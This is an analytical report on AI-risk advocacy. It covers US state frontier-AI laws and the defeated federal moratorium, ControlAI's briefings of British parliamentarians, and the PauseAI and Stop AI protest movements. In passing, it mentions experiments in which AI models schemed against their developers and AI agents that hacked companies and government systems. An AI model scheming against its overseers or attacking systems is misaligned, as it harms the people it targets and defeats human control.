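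*Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* (Heer, 2025) quotes a report in *The American Prospect* that the text Hochul substituted was favoured by technology interests that had recently held fundraisers for her. Much of the final text closely follows SB 53, which AI-risk groups had sponsored in California. So companies in New York asked for the compromise that campaigners had accepted in California.

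New York's legislators kept some stricter terms. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a regulator that can write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, adds that large developers must tell the state who owns them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
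|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
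| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for some employees | No |
| Largest fines | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws are weak by the standards of 2024, but they make it illegal for a company to break its published promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's law and could owe millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

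### The 99 to 1 vote

Neither law would have had much effect if Congress had banned enforcement of such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money for broadband and AI.

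The bill provided $500 million in new money, but critics warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). That risk created new opponents, because it gave even governors with no interest in AI a reason to object.

Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents of the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors. More than 100 consumer and children's groups also opposed the moratorium, as did unions and religious organisations. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* also mentions bereaved parents and AI safety advocates.

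Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with a large music industry and a law against AI imitations of artists, was the loudest Republican critic in the Senate. On the weekend before the vote, she made a deal with Cruz under which the ban would last five years and states could still enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses.

The deal lasted about a day. Advocacy groups argued that a loophole would still undo Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis led a furious backlash from the populist right, according to *Senate drops AI moratorium budget bill*. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell to propose deleting the ban. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with Cruz voting against his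 own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

### Who defeated the ban?

The vote count makes the result look more one-sided than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats voted to delete the ban, four Republicans were enough to reach 51. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes "a handful" of Republican dissenters, who objected to deepfakes, lost jobs and interference with states' rights. Once Blackburn had rejoined them, Cruz probably could not win, and his colleagues had nothing to gain by voting with him. Most of the 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of what changed senators' minds.

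Blackburn's reversal matters most, and its two explanations are hard to separate. The advocacy groups gave her a reason that fitted what she had said all along, and Bannon and Davis gave her a political problem with her own party's voters. She had cause to care about both, because she began a campaign for governor of Tennessee a few weeks later. She explained her decision, without mentioning catastrophic risk, by saying that technology companies could continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports.

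Republican leaders also had few votes to spare in a fight over the ban. They passed the whole bill later that day only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. The Daily Caller News Foundation noted that deleting the ban removed a major obstacle for some conservatives uneasy about voting for the bill.

There is little evidence that AI-risk groups were decisive. They opposed the ban, but Axios doesn't name any of them in its account of how advocates beat it, and no known step in its defeat depended on them. They probably added staff and technical knowledge to a coalition that could have won anyway. Bannon does share some of their fears, and in October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. But that was three months after the vote, and his side's objections to the ban in July had at least as much to do with distrust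 of big technology companies as with those fears.

AI-risk groups still benefited greatly. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and California's was considering SB 53. Either governor would have found it easier to veto a bill that their state could not enforce.

### The executive order and federal pre-emption now

Supporters of the ban tried again in Congress that autumn and failed. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes Republicans as openly split by then. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws.

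The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a pre-emption law for Congress, but told them not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. A person close to the White House said Andreessen Horowitz "helped guide the administration" on the order's contents, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Transformer.

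Only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law, not an executive order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. The order can still discourage legislators who fear a lawsuit or the loss of federal money, but that effect is hard to measure because it would consist of bills that are never introduced.

Congress has since considered combining pre-emption with federal oversight of AI developers. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group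 thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The federal government would gain a power much like the one Newsom refused to put into Californian law two years earlier. Defeating the 2025 ban may have helped bring about this change, because companies that want a single national rule now have to offer more to get it. AI also became far more capable during those 14 months, which may explain it just as well.

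No general pre-emption law had passed by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect state laws to keep differing, though they think a federal standard is possible.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

A bill has to get through a series of decisions, usually in committees, in two chambers and on a governor's or president's desk. If there are five such decisions and supporters have an 80 per cent chance of winning each, the bill becomes law only 33 per cent of the time, even though opponents are weaker at every stage. SB 1047 won every important vote in the legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

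The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied this advantage in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They took a largely random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed people on the different sides, and followed each issue for about four years. Policy did not change on roughly six in ten of the issues, but when it did, the change was usually substantial.

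They also found only a weak link between money and winning. The richer side won about half the time. One reason is that rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, so a dispute rarely sets all the rich groups against all the poor ones. Another is that wealthy interests did well in earlier contests, and existing policy already reflects those wins. A company that has the rules it wants needs only to prevent change, so its wealth won't lead to many new wins. The finding doesn't mean that money has no influence on policy.

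The AI cases mostly fit this pattern. In 2024, companies that wanted to keep building models without new legal duties were defending the status quo. They had more money than their opponents, and they won. In July 2025, the status quo was the states' existing power to pass laws. Companies that wanted to remove that power lost, even though they again had more money and had support from the White House and some of the richest firms in the world.

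SB 53 and the RAISE Act are partial exceptions, since campaigners did change the status quo. They did so by dropping most of SB 1047's demanding requirements, which gave companies less reason to oppose the bills. Both laws are also small steps, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues found that successful changes tend to be large.

Four episodes can't prove the theory, partly because the coalitions differed so much. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on a few companies to prevent a danger that many people doubted. The proposed federal ban threatened nearly every group that had won a state AI law or hoped to. An attack on existing powers unites its opponents because each already knows what it could lose. Supporters of a new law have to build a coalition first, and AI-risk groups have never built one nearly as broad as the coalition of 2025. The 2025 order also shows a limit to defending the status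 quo, since a president can act without winning a vote.

### What the partners gained

Economic Security California Action got CalCompute into both Californian bills. SB 53 gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan CalCompute, but that body starts work only if the legislature provides the money. In Washington, children's groups and artists preserved the state laws that protect children and artists.

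AI-risk groups gave up little of their own policy to win allies. They dropped the audits, the larger fines and the ban on unsafe releases to satisfy governors and companies. To keep their allies, they mostly had to broaden their bills and emphasize other people's concerns. They also put some friendships at risk. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, warned in a passage quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He thought it would turn a group of technology enthusiasts with one particular worry into a general anti-AI movement. Anton Leicht's case against building a popular movement raises a similar concern. The blogger replied that Wiener had already weakened the bill and the companies had fought it anyway, so moderation had gained nothing.

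A greater danger is that the partners will make separate deals. Blackburn's deal with Cruz would have protected laws on children and artists while preventing states from enforcing laws on catastrophic risk for five years. It collapsed because the children's groups did not trust the wording and the populist right opposed any ban on state laws. Trump made a similar offer in his order by telling his advisers to leave child-safety laws alone. If Congress writes an exemption that children's groups trust, AI-risk groups may have to defend SB 53 and the RAISE Act with far fewer allies.

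## ControlAI's campaign among British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, asked British politicians to sign a statement with the word "extinction" in its first sentence. The sponsors of the American state bills, by contrast, did not need legislators to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. By May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatures, with about three people working on the British Parliament. Its backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

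The statement begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, a reference to a one-sentence warning from 2023. It then praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

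A politician could sign the statement without being sure that AI might kill everyone. The first sentence reports what other people have said, and the last asks the Labour government to do what its 2024 manifesto promised, so a Labour MP who signed was mostly endorsing party policy. Only the claim about security is entirely the signatories' own.

### Getting the meetings

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began in late 2024. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work there, first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow. She explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that writing to people cold worked better than expected. She followed up until she got an answer, and at the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleague she should see next.

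Parliamentarians had a practical reason to accept a briefing. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Hardly anyone in these offices has time to study AI, so a free 45-minute briefing is useful even to a sceptic. It resembles the free labour that Hall and Deardorff described, except that ControlAI offered it to strangers as well as allies.

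By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. About one in three of the politicians she met had signed by May 2025. A year later the share was 48.5 per cent, not counting those who signed without a meeting, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

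Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs (7 per cent) had signed.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and in early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The totals only partly support this. ControlAI went from roughly 25 signatures in May 2025 to just over 100 in early December, about 11 a month, but then added only about five a month until May 2026. In August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the total as more than 125. Perhaps the most willing politicians had already signed, or the staff had turned to other work.

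The pace was still unusual. The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including these three:

| Campaign | Parliamentarians who signed | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | A statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 246 | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
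| People's Pledge | 87 | About 12 months | 3 to 5 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

ControlAI's speed is more impressive because MPs already knew the subjects of the other three campaigns well. But the Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, collected signatures from 64 per cent of the House of Commons, and led to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

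### An extinction warning in private

When ControlAI first showed its statement to a few MPs and staff, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept it, but showed politicians the 2023 warning and its list of signatories so that they didn't have to rely on her own view of the danger. She also explained who Hinton and Bengio were. Some politicians read down the page and remarked on the names they recognised.

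Most of the politicians knew little about AI beyond using ChatGPT for simple tasks, so García Martínez explained why experts were worried. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI system on data and do not fully understand the result. She described experiments in which AI models had schemed against their developers. She pointed out that bridges, medicines and aircraft must meet safety standards before anyone may use them. She also cited a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.

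Politicians raised objections, which she could answer on the spot. Some suspected that technology bosses were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She cited Hinton's departure from Google, and employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak freely. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, so she suggested asking whether boards always prevent harm. Another interrupted to ask what a single politician could do, and she has since tried to mention practical steps earlier.

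Extinction warnings do poorly in message tests on the British public, but survey respondents usually just read a few lines alone. A politician in a private meeting hears the warning from a prepared speaker and can ask questions. The campaign also needed to convince only some of the politicians it met.

The signing rate overstates how persuasive the message was, because the people who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to it than their colleagues. ControlAI started with cold outreach to all lawmakers, according to *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026). By February 2026, García Martínez had briefed fewer than one in ten of Westminster's roughly 1,400 lawmakers. ControlAI also never tested a milder statement on a similar group. The campaign proved the early advisers wrong about the word "extinction", but a statement about security alone might have won more signatures.

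### Why a few contacts can go far

ControlAI also has an online tool that helps people email their representatives. By early 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used it to send over 160,000 messages. British subscribers to its mailing list sent a little over 10,000 of these, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures, according to the forum post. This is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two meetings. García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs take the subject more seriously, which may have helped indirectly.

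Campaigners tend to target the legislators they expect to win over, which usually makes it hard to tell whether messages from constituents work. The political scientist Daniel Bergan avoided this problem in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) by choosing the targets at random. Campaigners for a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire asked supporters to email some state legislators and not others. The emails made a legislator roughly 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

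*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Richard Cole, 2015) reports a similar experiment by telephone in Michigan. Constituents rang randomly chosen state legislators about a bill against school bullying, and the calls raised the chance of a vote in favour by about 12 percentage points. If 45 of 100 legislators would otherwise have supported a bill, an effect of that size would turn a defeat into a win by 57 to 43.

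Both experiments involved fairly few legislators, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. British MPs have less freedom in how they vote than American state legislators, because party managers tell them how to vote on most bills. Emails from constituents would probably persuade more MPs to sign a statement or ask a question than to vote against the government.

A few messages can matter partly because politicians often don't know what their constituents think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 about nine issues. Politicians of both parties, especially Republicans, thought their constituents were much more conservative than those constituents actually were. Broockman and Skovron suggest this may be because Republican voters were more likely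 to contact their legislators.

In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar errors among senior staff in the US Congress. The staff who relied most on business and conservative groups for information misjudged public opinion most. This is a correlation, so staff who already held mistaken views may have chosen to listen to those groups.

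British politicians may have a similar problem with AI. Several told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about its benefits, but that they rarely heard about the risks. Her YouGov figures may therefore have been new to them. But people who use ControlAI's email tool are also a small, unrepresentative group, and an MP who judged public opinion by their messages could easily overestimate how many voters worry about extinction. A petition on superintelligence on UK Parliament's website had only 63 signatures in June 2026, though that may just be because nobody publicised it.

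### From signatures to a proposed ban

Signing a statement requires very little of a backbencher, but some signatories have since done more. In January 2026 peers raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium, and repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider a ban.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from 11 MPs in three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would put a definition of superintelligence into British law for the first time. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with Sobel on the proposal.

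On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligent AI. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It would also restrict work that leads towards superintelligence and require the government to seek an international agreement. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

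This letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement, because its signatories asked for something the government had already refused. More than 70 people signed it, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. They may not all be the same people, but ControlAI evidently found plenty of support for its stronger demand.

The bill had little chance of becoming law. Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said it would not support the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

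Another signatory, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, obtained a backbench debate for 19 November. Such a debate can embarrass ministers but can't oblige them to act. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on the subject in the main chamber of the House of Commons.

### The missing AI bill

More than two years after Labour's manifesto promise, the government has not introduced a bill on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI wrote one with lawyers' help and presented it to the prime minister's office. In the autumn of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*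 (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but copyright law does not forbid training such models in general.

By then ControlAI's supporters were no longer the only people calling for a law. Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI bill in September, as The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reports. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI, including the lack of any power to inspect a model before release or to block its release.

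On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could improve themselves without human control. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, asked AI companies to be open and to work with the AI Security Institute, and promised to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions the cyber security bill, but not Sobel's shutdown power or a law on advanced AI.

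The September letter had also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, so ControlAI's supporters got part of what they wanted, though they probably weren't the main cause. In the preceding months, AI agents had attacked government systems in several countries, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Burnham's office said his concern came from conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office too, but apparently under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer.

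ControlAI had collected nearly all of the original signatures by May, so the new incidents can't explain them. The campaign most plausibly contributed to the events of the autumn by helping dozens of MPs and peers understand the issue and have a bill ready to introduce before the incidents happened.

### Who sees the ministers

In Britain the government decides most of what Parliament debates and passes, so a minister's support matters more than that of many backbenchers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations, according to the forum post's count of official records, while ControlAI had about one. At the department then responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone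 outside industry.

The comparison exaggerates ControlAI's disadvantage, because the group mostly sought out backbenchers and peers. Companies also don't always use their access to play down the danger. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he gave his warning. But companies can make their case directly to the people who would write an AI bill, while ControlAI has mostly had to reach them through other politicians.

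### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad, and says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany. In Canada, a single employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers have supported the campaign, close to the one-in-three rate ControlAI achieved in its first months in Britain. The group also says its work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI, at which its staff gave evidence.

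Progress in the United States looks slower. In about nine months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 congressional offices, using the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee. American legislators have much larger staffs than British ones, so a group there can more easily end up talking only to aides. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The attacks by AI agents had already alarmed Congress, so the plan is only weak evidence that the briefings worked.

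## PauseAI, Stop AI and the dispute over a mass movement

ControlAI warned politicians about extinction in private meetings, while other groups gave the same warning at public protests. Their largest protests grew from two people in 2023 to about 1,000 in November 2026. AI-risk campaigners disagree about whether a bigger movement would help them.

### The groups and their demands

PauseAI wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Its first British protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had just two people, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The group doesn't allow its members to break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

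That rule led to the creation of Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban. According to PauseAI, quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Several Stop AI members faced trial over protests at OpenAI's headquarters, and in November 2025 someone from the public defender's office walked on stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena. Stop AI also treats other AI-risk campaigners as opponents. In February 2025 one of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

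Stop AI lost momentum in late 2025. Fortune reports that Kirchner disappeared after an alleged assault on another of the group's leaders, and that Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

Reichstadter had been one of three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices in September 2025. Another, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer that a one-day PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore, and that you pressure a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying".

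Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race, which asks the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. A company would have to pause only if its rivals did too, so the demand tests the common excuse that a company builds dangerous systems only because others would. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) explains that he joined a march because of this demand and would have avoided one that just called AI bad.

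Two newer groups have wider concerns. Pull the Plug, a British group, campaigns against what it calls the undemocratic control of AI by big technology companies. Irreplaceable, a US group, started in August 2026, and its founders include climate activists and leaders of unions and civil-rights organisations, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

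| Protest | Main demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February 2026 (PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others) | AI company heads publicly support a pause | More than 300 |
| San Francisco, March 2026 (Stop the AI Race) | Company heads promise to pause if their rivals do | About 150 |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 (Stop the AI Race) | Company heads promise to pause if their rivals do | Hundreds |
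| 50 US cities and campuses, 20 October 2026 (Irreplaceable) | A freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules | About two dozen in San Francisco, dozens at one New York college |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November 2026 | A formal moratorium on advanced AI | About 1,000 |
| London, 5 December 2026 (Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug) | AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion | Hundreds |

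The March figure comes from a participant's account, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, and the July figure from Hunter (2026), *Photos*. The November figure comes from a brief news report, Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, and may be rough. If it is right, PauseAI's largest crowd more than tripled in nine months, doubling about every five months. Attendance at the British branch's protests had previously doubled about every seven months, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. At the faster pace, PauseAI would reach its imagined march of a million people in about four years, but a forecast based on two crowds is unreliable. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race drew hundreds in July but only about two dozen on a Thursday morning in September, according to Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

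### What the protests have achieved

PauseAI has had some influence beyond press coverage. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge on AI safety. PauseAI has also recruited committed volunteers. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes one who put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years.

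In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, Foot reports. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, trace the wider surge of attention to 9 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. AI agents had also been hacking companies. PauseAI gave people who were already alarmed a campaign to join. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had earlier argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that shocking events mostly amplify movements that already exist.

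On the day PauseAI protested outside Downing Street that month, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government had to "heed the warnings", referring to warnings from people who develop AI rather than from the protesters.

There is no sign that Stop AI or the hunger strikers changed any company's plans. Stop the AI Race could claim more influence, since several company heads spoke in favour of a coordinated slowdown that September. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a detailed plan and that Altman supported pacing development. This is close to what the marchers had asked for in March and July, but the hacking and Coxon's resignation explain the timing better than the marches do.

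### When small protests change votes

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because big crowds gather where many people already agree with the protesters. Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used the weather to get around this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people away from some of them. The researchers compared places that had been about equally likely to get rain, so it was a matter of chance which ones stayed dry and had bigger rallies.

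In places where it stayed dry, the local movement was stronger afterwards, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote, so the protesters must have influenced people who didn't protest.

Irreplaceable's walkout in October 2026 was the AI protest most like the Tea Party rallies, with events in many places on one day, two weeks before an election. But the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters and an obvious party for its supporters to vote for. A thousand people in one city are also less likely to worry a particular legislator than a hundred people in each of ten districts.

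In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, led newspapers and members of Congress to talk about civil rights. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters started the violence, the discussion turned to crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968 to estimate that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

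Civil-rights marchers gained sympathy partly because the public saw other people hurting them. AI protesters usually meet security guards and indifferent office workers. A hunger strike adds some drama, but the public sees the strikers harming themselves, so it doesn't make the company look at fault in the same way.

Insulate Britain shows how a group can be disliked and still draw attention to its cause. In 2021 its members blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. Most of the public disapproved, and the group said its direct action had failed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the protests nevertheless made insulation a much more prominent issue, and that moderate groups then won real policy changes. This is weaker evidence than the rainfall studies, because energy bills rose steeply over the following year and would have drawn attention to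 insulation anyway.

### The radical flank effect

In Rogers's account, Insulate Britain had a radical flank effect, which is the help or harm that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates. Experiments have found both helpful and harmful effects.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and two colleagues, found that extreme protest actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and support for the cause itself in five. Participants read about protesters for causes such as animal rights, who either behaved moderately or did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. People who read about the extreme actions thought them immoral and so identified less with the protesters.

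*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), which two of the same researchers wrote with the sociologist Brent Simpson, reports two experiments with about 2,800 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In each experiment, everyone read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

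The two results are compatible because an extreme act reduces support for the people who commit it, but can help a separate group that the public sees as better by comparison. This is consistent with a survey of 1,415 British people before and after a week of road protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil, in which Rogers took part. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth, though this correlation may partly reflect a growing interest in climate change.

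AI-risk groups may not get the benefit, because it depends on the public telling the groups apart. People who don't know the groups could easily confuse Stop AI with PauseAI or Stop the AI Race. Groups have therefore tried to distance themselves from anything that sounds violent. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. In clips that had surfaced, Sherman said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and burn them down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

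### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server over the previous couple of years. Within two days police arrested two other people for shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to him.

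PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". PauseAI and Stop AI had also condemned violence the previous November, when a threat purportedly made by an activist led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices.

The attack's effect on public opinion is unclear. Some social media users cheered it, but they are not a representative sample of the public. People still joined PauseAI in large numbers five months later, though more might have joined without the attack.

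### The case for a movement

Many AI-risk campaigners turned to the public because they were disappointed with the results of their private efforts. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union was preparing to delay parts of its AI Act. Transformer calls the gains of the insider strategy "fragile" because of these setbacks. The criticism applies better to the American order than to Britain's AI Security Institute, which survived a change of government without the support of a movement.

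Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape them. He said that if the AI-risk community stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI likewise argue that an organised constituency changes what politicians can do without political risk, even when those politicians already agree.

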